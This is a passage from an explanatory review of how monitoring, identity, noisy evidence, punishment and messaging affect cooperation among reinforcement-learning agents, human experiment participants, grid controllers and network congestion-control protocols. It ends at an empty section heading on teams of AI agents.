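Agents with no built-in concern for others responded quite differently to names. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents by Q-learning. In this method, an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators each earned 0.2, and two defectors each lost 0.2. If only one defected, it earned 0.3 and the other lost 0.3.

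In the runs that tested identity, agents first chose whom to play. They saw each candidate's last one, five or ten actions. In three of the six settings, they also saw a five-digit binary code identifying the candidate. The researchers ran each setting 20 times, for 200,000 rounds.

Without identity codes, the length of the record of past actions made no significant difference to final cooperation. With codes and a record of only one past action, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of interactions, significantly less than in any other setting. With codes and a record of five or ten past actions, both sides cooperated in more than 50% of interactions, and the codes no longer had a significant effect.

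Son and colleagues explain this through selective exploitation. If an agent sees only that a candidate cooperated last time, it can't tell whether the candidate cooperates with everyone or is a retaliator, which cooperates only with agents whose last action was cooperative. This makes it risky for a defector to pick a victim, and defectors that keep meeting retaliators learn to cooperate.

An identity code removes much of this risk. A defector can learn that agent 13 never retaliates and keep choosing it. Other agents avoid choosing defectors, so a defector plays mostly with the partner it has picked and has little else to learn. A cooperator like agent 13 learns more slowly than its exploiters because it is a popular choice, so it plays many partners in each round and has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it.

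When agents can see five or ten of a partner's past actions, they can respond to how it has behaved and rely less on the code. A rule such as "defect against anyone who has mostly defected" applies to all 31 potential partners, so a cooperator no longer needs to learn about each exploiter separately.

Longer records also slowed the spread of cooperation. Without codes, cooperation took about 100,000 rounds to peak when agents saw five or ten past actions, but spread mostly within the first 50,000 when they saw only one. Retaliators have some defections on their record because they punish, while unconditional cooperators have almost none. A longer record therefore helps defectors identify unconditional cooperators and exploit them, which continues until most of the victims have become retaliators. Sugaya and Wolitzky found a similar theoretical result for cartels, where a firm can use data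 on its rivals to find where cheating is most profitable.

The result depends on agents being able to choose their partners. Two batteries on one line cannot switch to more forgiving neighbours. A trading program that can choose between locations or counterparties is more like Son and colleagues' defectors. In separate runs with random partners and no codes, agents with more neighbours defected more, which Son and colleagues attribute to agents meeting the same behaviour twice in a row less often. If so, a battery with one permanent neighbour should cooperate more readily than a trader with hundreds of counterparties.

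### Seeing what others do but not what they earn

Many agents that cooperate in gridworlds rely on reading one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) shows that agents can often cooperate without this information. During training, each agent saw what the others observed and did, but not their rewards. It learned to predict its own reward from its own experience, then used that predictor to estimate the rewards of the others. An agent that has eaten apples, for example, knows what an apple is worth to it and assumes that an apple is worth the same to its neighbour.

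The agents then used these estimates to apply a social preference. Some were benevolent and gained when other agents did well, while some were penalized for unequal outcomes. The researchers compared them with agents that had the same preferences but saw the true rewards, and with ordinary learners that had no social preference.

In Clean Up, agents with estimates of each other's rewards produced about as many apples as agents with the true rewards. Among agents that disliked inequality, those with estimates produced more, and their poorest agent earned more than twice as much. True rewards can mislead such agents, because one that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner too. If agents dislike being ahead strongly enough, they stop eating. The better version of the estimates avoided this by including what each agent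 was likely to earn next. The agents with true rewards in the main comparison did not look ahead, so the comparison is an imperfect test of hiding rewards.

In Harvest, production was higher when agents saw one another's true rewards, but nearly all of the extra apples went to one agent. When agents that disliked falling behind could see everyone's rewards, they almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total was −1,935. When the rewards were estimated instead, the version chosen in tuning had a weaker dislike of falling behind, and it kept harvesting.

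In Clean Up, a group of benevolent agents with access to true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but two of its five agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. The inequality-averse agents with estimated rewards collected about 12% less and split both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. As in the irrigation games, the group total is a poor measure of how the burden is shared.

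Most of these tests gave every agent a view of the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues cut the view to the usual 15 × 15 window, benevolent agents that used the estimates only to weight their learning updates kept cooperating, but cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed. Their estimates of others' current rewards were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead now estimated each agent's prospects from a view of a different part of the map, so the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation. The look-ahead had been essential with a full view, so a designer who tested only that case would have picked the version that fails with a partial view.

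Rewards can stay private, which is encouraging for infrastructure, but during training each agent received every other agent's complete stream of observations and actions. For a battery, that would mean its neighbour's sensor feed and command log. In the main tests, the agents also all valued the same things. When two of the five agents valued apples at twice the normal rate, the others had no way of knowing. The agents still cooperated, but the group didn't give more apples to those that valued them more, with either estimated or true rewards. A battery that sells reserve power and one that trims a factory's peak demand differ far more than these agents did, because they earn money from different events.

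### What the players could do with the information

The ordinary learners in Mohamed and colleagues' experiments saw the entire map, including every other agent, and still rarely cleaned the river. So seeing everything is not enough to make agents cooperate if they care only about their own reward. Where better information helped, the players had some reason to respond to it cooperatively. The students in Clean Up cared about their reputation, and the designers gave the agents a similar concern. Son and colleagues' agents had no such concern, and when they could recognise one another but knew little about past behaviour, the defectors among them exploited the situation.

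The responses available to players also mattered. Janssen's players couldn't fine anyone, so without chat they could only respond to a greedy neighbour by harvesting faster, which is itself a defection. In that case, spotting a free-rider early only spreads the free-riding sooner. A plant is in much the same position if it learns that its neighbours are neglecting a shared duty and can only respond by neglecting it too. In Clean Up, a player who saw from the bars that others had done their share could take the next turn at the river, and could also fine someone who had not.

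Names and records seem to work best together, but the support for this is uneven because only Son and colleagues varied the two separately. None of the experiments here included the full comparison for people or for agents in a gridworld.

A controller trained only to earn revenue resembles Son and colleagues' agents more than the students. If it receives a neighbour's identity, it can learn straight away how that neighbour reacts and when it does not respond to a lapse. The controller's own published record gives it no direct incentive unless someone attaches a payment or a penalty to that record. The record may still affect the controller through its owner, who has to deal with regulators and other owners, but only if the owner reads it and changes how the controller behaves.

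## Does better information change who retaliates, and how often?

A player who spots a free-rider needs some way to respond. Retaliation can vary in how heavy the penalty is, how often someone imposes it, and how often it hits a party that did nothing wrong. Better information can change one of these without changing the others.

A simple fine shows how they are connected. Take the two controllers from the alarm example, where over-using the shared resource once gains 2. Suppose an operator now meters each of them separately and fines a controller whenever its own alarm sounds. The alarm sounds with probability $q$ if that controller over-uses and $f$ if it doesn't. A fine $F$ deters over-use if

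$$F(q - f) \ge 2.$$

If the alarm catches 90% of over-use ($q = 0.9$) and wrongly flags restraint 10% of the time ($f = 0.1$), a fine of 2.5 is enough to deter over-use. A controller that always shows restraint still pays an average of 0.25 per round in undeserved fines. If the alarm catches only 20% of over-use and $f$ stays the same, the fine must rise to 20, and undeserved fines average 2 per round. Mutual restraint earns each controller 3 per round and mutual over-use earns 1, so these fines would cancel the gain from restraint unless the operator returned the money. Once all controllers comply, every fine is a mistake, and the frequency of fines depends only on $f$.

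### People punish more on worse evidence

*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) tested what people do when they might punish the wrong person. Groups of four, mostly students in Bonn, played ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Each player then received a reading of what each of the others had contributed, and could spend tokens to deduct three times as many from any of them. Depending on the treatment, the readings were right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. A wrong reading was a random number, and two players could get different readings of the same person.

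The researchers expected less punishment as the readings got worse. Instead, players punished on 12.8% of opportunities with perfect readings, 17.5% with 90% accuracy, and 25.2% with 50% accuracy. They also punished a little more mildly, spending 1.84 tokens each time at 50% accuracy compared with 2.20 when readings were perfect. (Only the difference in frequency between the perfect and 50% treatments is clearly significant.)

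At 50% accuracy, groups that could punish earned 31.2 tokens per player per round, and groups that could not earned 35.3. Earnings would have been 30 if nobody contributed or punished and 42 if everyone contributed fully. The option to punish therefore lowered earnings, partly because of how people reacted to being punished. Those who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens for each punishment point they received, but those who had contributed at least the average cut theirs by about 0.5. These reactions were much the same at every level of accuracy, so people who had contributed well did not seem to allow for inaccurate readings.

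Deterrence would have required fewer and heavier penalties, or none. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) calculate the smallest penalty that would keep a self-interested player contributing in a similar game. For a reading of zero in a group of five, each supposed to contribute 20 tokens, that penalty is 13.6 tokens if readings are always right, 15.3 at 90% accuracy, and 30.2 at 50%. The students in the earlier experiment instead punished more often but more lightly.

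### A heavier threat with the same errors

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied the strength of punishment as well as the accuracy of the public record. Groups of three played 50 rounds. In each round, a player either kept 20 tokens or contributed them all, which paid every member 10 tokens. In the noisy treatments, the public record showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10% of the time, but never showed a non-contributor as a contributor. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target under regular punishment and six under strong punishment, which had no limit on a player's losses in a round.

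| Record | Punishment | Tokens contributed | Punishment points received | Net payoff | Share of "no contribution" records that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | – | 22.80 | 0 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 | 0 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 | 0 |
| Noisy | None | 4.04 | – | 22.02 | 2% |
| Noisy | Regular | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 | 8% |
| Noisy | Strong | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 | 29% |

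(Figures are averages per player per round. The last column follows from the average contributions and the 10% error rate.)

With regular punishment, noise more than doubled the number of punishment points and led to the lowest payoffs. The loss in payoffs relative to no punishment appears in a regression but not in a simpler test on group averages, so it is less certain than the rise in punishment. Strong punishment kept contributions high despite the noise and required fewer points, but each point took away so much that players earned about the same as with no punishment.

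The share of false accusations is highest where the threat of punishment works best, because most people contribute and few real offences are left. An operator that saw a growing share of mistaken penalties might conclude that its meters were getting worse, when in fact more plants were complying.

A heavy penalty may not deter people when the chance of detection is low, even though it can make up for that low chance in the formula for fines. Sousa (2010) found that a punishment system did not promote cooperation when the probability of enforcement was low. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* (Baumann and Friehe), potential violators responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to its size. A learning program could also respond too little to a heavy but unlikely penalty, because a penalty it has almost never received in training has little effect on its estimates.

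### Sellers that learned price wars

Programs can learn to retaliate on ambiguous evidence without anyone telling them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learning sellers into a market adapted from Green and Porter's cartel model. Each seller chose one of 15 output levels, from 70 to 105. The price equalled the demand level, which was 290 or 310 with equal chance, minus their total output. On average, each seller would earn 10,000 per period by producing 100 under competition, or 11,250 by producing 75 in a perfect cartel. The sellers could not communicate, and each saw only the last period's price.

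If a seller produces 75 and the price is 140, it can't tell from the price alone whether its rival produced 75 when demand was weak or 95 when demand was strong.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the sellers captured this share of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made:

| What each seller saw | Constant demand | Two demand levels |
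|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' past output | 84% | 80% |
| Only the past price | 90% | 76% |

With varying demand, hiding the rival's output lowered average profit only slightly, from about 10,997 to 10,953. This raw gap probably understates the effect, because seeing only the price also made learning easier. A seller that tracks prices has 37 situations to learn about, whereas one that tracks both outputs has 225. With constant demand, where the price reveals the rival's output, the price-only sellers did better. After adjusting for the easier learning, Calvano and colleagues attribute a loss of about nine percentage points to poor monitoring. When demand varied much more, between 250 and 350, the price-only sellers still captured 72%, compared with 84% for sellers that saw both outputs.

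The sellers remembered only one period, so they couldn't count how long a price war had lasted. They still learned a rule that ends price wars, which is to produce more when the last price was lower. After the price falls, both sellers expand output. The price stays low but recovers slightly, so they expand a little less in the next period, and this continues until output returns to its original level. To check that this was punishment, the researchers forced one seller to overproduce. Its rival produced more in response, and then both gradually returned to their earlier output.

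Weak demand set off the same response as cheating, so sellers regularly punished rivals that had not cheated. When demand varied more, the learned rule hardly reacted to changes among higher prices and responded only to large falls. The sellers became more tolerant as their evidence got worse, unlike the students in Bonn, who became more punitive. Training may explain the difference, since a rule that started too many price wars would have earned less than a milder one, and training would have favored the milder rule.

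Calvano and colleagues suggest that such a model may fit intraday electricity markets. Their 2021 version adds the condition that the algorithms have enough time to learn. The learning curves run to two million periods, or 57 years at one decision every 15 minutes, so an owner would have to train a selling algorithm in simulation. The algorithms also always faced the partner they had trained with, and those from separate owners are less certain to settle on matching rules.

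### A public record of punishments

In the experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, agents learned whom to punish from a record of one another's punishments. Whenever an agent had another in range and could fire, the system recorded what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counted as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent received these records from the whole map.

Each agent used them to train a classifier, a network that looked at a scene and predicted the probability $\Psi$ that a member of the group would fire. The classifier then changed the agent's reward:

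- plus $\alpha$ if the agent fired and $\Psi$ was at least 0.5;
- minus $\beta$ if the agent fired and $\Psi$ was below 0.5;
- no change if the agent did not fire.

In the main runs, the penalty for going against the group ($\beta$) was twice the reward for siding with it ($\alpha$). Agents could still decide that shooting a rival was worth the penalty if it won them an apple.

The researchers tested this in a berry-planting game and in a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Groups with the classifier earned more than ordinary learners in both games, but they fired about as often in the berry game and more often in Clean Up. The improvement must therefore have come from a change in who got hit and why. With the record, an agent that free-rode or worked against the group's usual choice was more likely to be punished for it, which made it easier to learn not to do either.

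The researchers also trained the classifier using only the punishments each agent had witnessed. Groups trained this way did better than ordinary learners in Clean Up, but worse than groups with the public record. Their agents saw far fewer examples, which probably made the group's norm harder to learn. The comparison covered only Clean Up, with ten runs per condition.

A public record makes punishment more consistent, but it does not ensure that the punishment is deserved. The classifier copies whatever the group happened to punish early in training. In the berry game, some groups settled on growing blue berries, which no member preferred. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps because the gains faded if it kept learning. They suggest that once an offence disappears, the record no longer contains examples of it, and the classifier may stop predicting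 the group's disapproval.

### Aim matters more than frequency

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents decide whom to punish and how often in separate steps. Each agent first trains a detector that learns which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most. If the detector gives an action a higher probability than a random guess would, the agent treats it as a defection. Worse defections bring larger fines.

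An agent starts by punishing every defection it detects. It then divides time into windows and checks whether the other agent is defecting less:

$$p = 1 - \text{share of past windows in which punishment failed}.$$

If punishment failed in four out of ten windows, the agent punishes only 60% of later defections. It can fine only agents within its observation range, and in the tests a fine cost the punisher as much as the target.

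The method raised group rewards in all four gridworld games Tang and colleagues tried. Nearly all of the benefit came from its defection detector. With an untrained detector, the group's reward fell from 439 to 61 in a foraging game and from 25 to almost zero in a two-player coin game. When agents kept the trained detector but punished every defection it found, rewards changed by less than 0.2%, because agents that could learn had stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. Adjusting how often agents punished helped mainly against programs that always defected.

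A controller could try to exploit this rule by ignoring fines until its peers gave up. The learning opponents in the tests learned to cooperate instead, but the fines were large enough to cancel the gain from defecting. The detector also worked from accurate observations of agents in view, so the tests do not show how well it would work with false readings.

### One punisher or many

Giving one party the sole power to punish might prevent peers from reacting to bad evidence. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016), four players contributed to a pool. Either they could punish one another, or only a fifth person could punish them. Everyone received the same readings, which were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

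Only peers singled out players for punishment when their readings showed above-average contributions. When readings were 75% accurate, peers also punished much more than the central authority in the first half of the game. Their groups contributed more later, but the cost of punishment cancelled out the benefit. The central authority did not significantly raise contributions at any level of accuracy, and its punishment became less systematic as the readings got worse. With eight groups per treatment, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

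People seem to judge a central authority by whom it punishes. When Nicklisch and colleagues let players choose which rules to play under, central punishment became the most popular option only if readings were imperfect and the authority rarely punished contributors.

Requiring several people to agree before punishing is another possible safeguard, but the results conflict. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) found that majority votes raised cooperation and payoffs with or without noise, mainly by reducing the punishment of contributors. But van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens (2017) found that requiring agreement did not promote cooperation in a six-person game with noisy records. Even a sound decision to punish can fail in execution, and in an experiment by Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), gains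 fell by 45% when punishment was unreliable.

### What one controller can do to another

In most of these experiments, a player could single out another and harm it directly, but few infrastructure controllers can do that. In the earlier example of batteries A and B on one distribution line, an extra megawatt from A raises B's voltage by about 0.64%. If the line is at 104% of its normal voltage and B disconnects at 110%, A would need to add more than 9 MW to force B off, which is close to the most that many such lines can carry. A's own voltage would rise at least as much, so A would probably disconnect too, along with other equipment on the line.

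Most penalties that a battery or power plant faces come from someone other than a peer:

| Response | Who decides | Usual evidence | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to cut output or disconnect | Grid operator or utility | Live telemetry | Seconds to minutes |
| Settlement charge for missing a schedule | Market operator, under published rules | Metered totals for each interval | Days to weeks |
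| Loss of connection or market access | Utility or market operator | Tests, contracts, repeated failures | Weeks to months |
| Regulatory fine | Regulator or enforcement body | Logs, recordings, interviews | Months to years |
| End of voluntary restraint | A competing controller | Its own meter or a market price | The next decision |

These penalties vary greatly in severity and frequency. Settlement charges are routine and often small. A U.S. regulator can fine a company more than $1 million per day for a violation, but large fines are rare. Refusing to connect a plant would hurt its owner even more, but open-access rules generally prevent U.S. utilities from refusing a plant that meets the requirements.

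In a gridworld, an agent that sees an offender can usually get within range of it soon afterwards. Telemetry, by contrast, can carry readings across a continent without giving the recipient any control over the equipment. Even with a live feed of B's output, A could respond to a lapse only by complaining or lapsing too. The operator, however, can give orders and trigger charges, and a regulator can use old recordings to fine a plant it never watched live. Better telemetry therefore mostly strengthens institutions that can already punish.

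Because of how powers are divided in a grid, feuds between peers should be less likely than gridworld results suggest, and central penalties more likely. Owners should also have more reason to argue about data. A plant facing a settlement charge cannot usefully retaliate against a rival, but it can save money by showing that a meter was faulty, that two clocks disagreed, or that it had cut output on the operator's instructions. Standard interfaces don't report the reason for an action, so even an accurate reading may not settle the dispute. Owners also control many of the instruments, and an owner who expects a penalty has a reason to choose settings that hide small lapses. These are predictions, since none of the experiments tested learning controllers under central penalties and real telemetry.

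Feuds remain plausible where controllers can hurt one another through something they share. Electricity sellers can do this through the market price, as the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study did. Alberta's bidders may be a real case. Neighbouring grid operators could retaliate by withdrawing data points from their bilateral tables, but reliability rules require them to share much of this data, and withdrawing it would leave both less able to see a common danger.

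Grechenig and colleagues conclude that where evidence is weak, high standards of proof are better than milder punishment. To protect the grid, an operator can order a plant to reduce output based on one doubtful reading, since a mistaken order usually costs little and is easy to reverse. It can apply a higher standard to fines by waiting for an independent meter or a time-stamped recording to confirm the lapse.

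## What does a message add to a shared measurement?

Coordination often depends on what a controller will do next, which no meter records, whereas penalties depend on evidence of what it did. A controller can reveal its next action by explicit signalling, which means sending a message to inform others rather than just acting where they can observe it. Messages can also carry ordinary readings, in which case they serve the same purpose as telemetry. What a message adds depends on what the parties already know and whether they have a reason to mislead one another.

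### Two batteries with one owner

Suppose two batteries, A and B, are on the same line and have the same owner, so their controllers share a goal. In each round, each controller takes a reading at its own end of the line. Each reading is equally likely to be high or normal, independently of the other. If at least one reading is high, exactly one battery should charge, because two would overload the transformer. If both are normal, neither should charge.

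If each controller has only its own reading, no pair of rules is right more than 75% of the time. For example, if each battery charges when its own reading is high, both charge when both readings are high. One bit per round solves the problem if B sends its reading to A and stays idle, and A charges when either reading is high.

With a single round, an engineer can check all 16 pairs of rules by hand. If one round affects the next, as when batteries fill up, a good rule has to account for past readings, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Over three rounds, each controller has 14 possible histories of its own readings, which allows 16,384 rules per controller and about 268 million pairs. Over five rounds, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs.

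A planner with both sets of readings has even more rules to choose from, but it doesn't have to search through them because it can start with the last round, pick the best pair of actions for each situation, and work backwards. Separate controllers can't do this because A's best action depends on what B would do after each reading B might have had, and B's best rule depends on A's in the same way.

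Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000, proved how hard this problem is in the worst case. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, then added messages to the model. Together they give this ranking for teams that plan over a limited number of rounds:

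| What the controllers observe and share | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| Each observes the full state | P-complete: time grows as a power of the problem's size |
| Their readings together reveal the full state, and messages are free | P-complete |
| Their readings together leave gaps, and messages are free | PSPACE-complete: known exact methods take exponential time |
| Their readings together leave gaps, and messages are impossible or costly | NEXP-complete: provably no polynomial-time method, and probably doubly exponential time |

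Better sensors alone don't remove the difficulty. Bernstein and colleagues showed that with three or more controllers, the problem is still NEXP-complete when their combined readings reveal the full state but the controllers don't share them. If they share their readings freely, that case moves from the bottom of the table to the top. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a paper from October 2026, attributes the difference to the lack of a common belief about the state.

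A power company's control centre uses roughly this solution, since it collects readings from every site and plans for all of them. But Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, which doesn't describe a four-second poll well. When sending messages carries a penalty, communication doesn't make the general problem any easier in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied several narrower classes of problem, some of them much easier to solve than the general one, and found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class. Communication could still improve the team's performance.

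Pynadath and Tambe also proved that when messages are free, a team does best when every member sends its raw observations. If such a team already has complete telemetry, messages add nothing. Even a statement of intent would be redundant, because each controller could work out the others' next actions from the shared readings and the agreed plan. Controllers from different makers usually have no agreed plan, so messages about intent become useful.

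### Three ways to detect a full link

Computer networks show how much automated controllers can do with measurement alone. Many automated senders share each link, and if they send too much, packets of data build up in a queue at a switch or router until it overflows. Each sender has to choose its speed without knowing who else is sending.

The oldest common method of detecting network congestion uses only the sender's own packet losses. The receiver acknowledges packets as they arrive, so a missing acknowledgement suggests that a queue overflowed somewhere along the path, and the sender slows down. This is much like a battery controller inferring its neighbour's behaviour from its own voltage. The sender detects congestion only after packets are lost, and a faulty cable can cause the same loss.

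An Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) mark is one bit that a switch sets in a packet when its queue gets too long. The receiver reports the mark back to the sender, which can then slow down before packets are lost. But the mark doesn't show how long the queue is or how much to slow down. *HPCC* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes the trouble this caused in the data centres of Alibaba, a large cloud provider. Alibaba's existing congestion control method, DCQCN, relied on these marks and had 15 settings to tune. Senders began to slow down only after a queue had formed.

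Their replacement, HPCC, puts load readings in the packets themselves. Each switch on the path adds its queue length, the number of bytes it has sent, the link's capacity and a time stamp. The receiver copies these readings into its acknowledgement. For each link, the sender calculates

$$U = \frac{q}{BT} + \frac{r}{B},$$

where $q$ is the queue, $B$ the link's capacity, $T$ the round-trip time on an empty network, and $r$ the rate at which the link is sending. The sender takes the highest $U$ on the path. If the link is too full, it multiplies the amount of data it allows itself to have in transit by $0.95/U$, then adds a small amount to keep shares fair.

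A link that carries 100 gigabits per second with a round trip of 10 microseconds can hold 125 kilobytes in transit without a queue. If it is sending at full speed and has another 50 kilobytes waiting, $U$ is 1.4, so each sender cuts its data in transit by about 32%. The total falls from 175 to 119 kilobytes, and the queue should clear after one adjustment. An ECN mark would have shown only that the queue was too long.

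On a test network of 32 servers at 50% load, HPCC and DCQCN performed about equally well for a typical transfer, but HPCC did much better in the worst cases. Among transfers under 3 kilobytes, the slowest 1% took at least 53.9 times as long as on an empty network with DCQCN, and at least 2.7 times as long with HPCC. The 99th-percentile queue was 2.1 megabytes with DCQCN and 22.9 kilobytes with HPCC. In simulations at the same load, long transfers took about 1.24 times as long with HPCC as with other methods, because HPCC leaves 5% of each link unused and its readings take up space.

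Some of the improvement came from HPCC's limit on how much data each sender can have in transit, not from better information. The limit makes a sender stop by itself if feedback is late. When Li and colleagues added only this limit to DCQCN in simulation, it removed nearly all of the emergency pauses that congestion had caused.

Detailed readings also made it possible for senders to overreact. Two consecutive acknowledgements often describe almost the same queue, so a sender that responds fully to both cuts its traffic twice for one problem. In a simulation with 16 senders, this drove total traffic almost to zero, and then it oscillated. HPCC avoids the problem by calculating all adjustments within one round trip from the same starting value.

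The mark and the load readings both measure a shared resource, and neither shows what other senders will do next. HPCC's arithmetic works because every sender follows the same rule. If senders responsible for half the traffic ignored the readings in the example above, about 147 kilobytes would remain in transit, including 22 kilobytes in a queue. In a data centre, one company can make every server follow the rule. A successor, *HPCC++* (2025), was still a draft internet standard in January 2025.

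### Asking another device to wait

Protective relays often exchange a different kind of message. When a short circuit occurs on a branch line, the relays on the branch and the main line both detect the surge in current, but only the branch relay should trip, so that customers on other branches keep their supply. Without messages, engineers set the main relay to wait, typically about 0.3 seconds longer than the branch relay. With a fast link, the branch relay can send a blocking message as soon as it detects the fault. The main relay then has to wait only long enough for a message to arrive, often less than 0.1 seconds, and trips if none arrives.

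The blocking message combines a reading (the fault is on the branch) with a planned action (the branch relay will clear it). The main relay could determine the planned action from the branch relay's current readings if it also had that relay's settings, so the message substitutes for those settings. The message can also be wrong, because the branch breaker may jam, so engineers keep a slower timer that trips the main relay if the current stays high.

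Data networks use a similar request, with weaker protection against mistakes. A switch that is about to run out of space can send a pause request to the devices feeding it, which then stop sending. In a test cluster at Alibaba, a burst of traffic combined with a software bug caused one switch to send pause requests indefinitely, and traffic dropped across the whole network. Even without bugs, a pause can spread from switch to switch and stop senders that did not contribute to the congestion. Li and colleagues found that in the worst case, pauses suppressed a quarter of a data centre's network capacity.

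A message of intent might have helped in Northern Virginia in 2024, when data centres disconnected from the grid at the third voltage dip. After the second dip, a site could have warned the utility that one more would make it disconnect, and the utility could have stopped trying to re-energise the line. A list of each site's settings could have given the utility the same information in advance.

### When the parties want different things

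The two batteries had the same owner, so there was nothing to gain from a false reading. If they had separate owners and charging wore them out, each owner would prefer the other's battery to charge, and B might misreport its reading. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify or enforce. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cheap talk should make no difference, since each player does better by defecting whatever anyone has promised.

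People cooperate more after talking. Janssen and colleagues tested whether this effect depends on how easy it is to talk. They combined the 22 groups of students from Janssen's earlier token-harvesting game with 22 new ones. The earlier groups had four minutes to chat before each round in which chat was allowed. The new groups could chat only during the harvest and had to stop collecting tokens to type. In the new groups with limited sight, a message reached only players within six cells of the sender.

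Groups sent about 10 messages per round, down from about 50. Groups that started without chat harvested more once chat began under either arrangement, but their harvests rose significantly more with the separate chat period. These gains did not differ significantly between players who saw the whole grid and those who saw only a small circle. Janssen and colleagues conclude that restricting communication hurt groups more than restricting sight.

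The comparison mixes two changes, because the new arrangement made talking costly and also removed the chance to agree on a plan before anyone started harvesting. Sight seemed to affect how long the benefit of talking lasted. After the separate chat periods ended, groups with full sight still harvested about 129 tokens more per round than groups that had not yet chatted. With limited sight, the difference was about 25 tokens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Agreements probably last longer when people can check that others are keeping them.

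The number of messages did not predict success. When players had to give up tokens to type messages, the group that improved most sent only 14 in three rounds, and its harvest rose from 325 to 524 tokens per round. Another group sent 55 messages and improved by 9%. Successful groups often combined statements about what everyone should do with commitments to do it. Janssen and colleagues suggest that these commitments were convincing partly because players gave up tokens to type them. A controller can send promises without giving up anything, so its promises lack this source of credibility.

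### Why unenforceable reports can work

Repeated-game theory offers another reason to believe cheap talk, and it can apply to machines with private readings. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) gives the example of firms that see only their own sales. A firm with low sales may suspect that a rival has secretly cut its price, while firms with normal sales suspect nothing. If they all announce their sales, they have a common record to base punishment on.

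The firms still need a reason to tell the truth. In *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Compte (1998) pointed out that players will not want to report evidence that triggers a punishment if the punishment hurts them too. With at least three players, the group may be able to detect a lapse without a report from everyone. Compte proved that sufficiently patient players can then sustain nearly any outcome that all of them prefer to permanent defection. He also found that delaying the reports can reduce the losses needed for deterrence, much as publishing the alarm record every second round did in the earlier example.

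*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) gives a two-player case in which cooperation is impossible without talk. The case translates easily to two grid operators with a meter at each end of a shared line. In each round the flow is high or low with equal probability. A maintained meter is right 99% of the time, and a neglected one 50% of the time. Each operator earns 2 per round if both maintain their meters and 0 if neither does. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other earns 3.

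An operator can't tell from its own reading whether the other operator has maintained its meter, so neglect is never punished. Without reports, neither operator maintains its meter, however patient it is. Suppose instead that both announce their readings after each round, and both maintain their meters until the first time the announcements differ. If both maintain their meters and report truthfully, the announcements differ in about 2% of rounds. If either neglects its meter, they differ in half of rounds, whatever that operator announces. Lying about the reading from a maintained meter produces a mismatch 98% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, following the arrangement is worth 1.70 per round on average, and neglecting the meter once lowers that to 1.06.

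Neither operator can verify the other's announcement, but each can compare it with its own reading, and that is enough to give both a reason to report honestly. This matters for infrastructure because owners control many of the instruments used to monitor them. But the scheme works only if an operator can't find out the right answer without taking a reading. If a public forecast accurately predicted the flow, an operator could neglect its meter, copy the forecast and still match the other's reading. Publishing more data could therefore weaken this kind of check.

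Awaya and Krishna also give an example in which talk can't help. The two players' signals agree when both defect and are unrelated otherwise, so a player that defects alone can announce random signals, which look exactly like an honest player's reports.

If all parties receive the same signal, base their behaviour on public information and share a source of random numbers, cheap talk generally doesn't widen the range of outcomes they can sustain. The economist Takuo Sugaya proved that sufficiently patient players can usually cooperate without messages even when their signals are private. In theory, messages therefore matter most when readings are private and patience is limited. They can also matter when true data arrive late. Spector (2019) shows in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* that firms may profit from exchanging unverifiable sales figures even if the real ones come out later,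 because they can correct an unexpected shift in market shares without a price war.

These theorems cover what parties could sustain, but not the simpler use of talk to choose a plan. Janssen's students used their chat to divide the grid and agree when to start harvesting. Two learning controllers with a message channel wouldn't automatically do either, since at first neither would know what the other's messages meant.

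### Teams of AI agents

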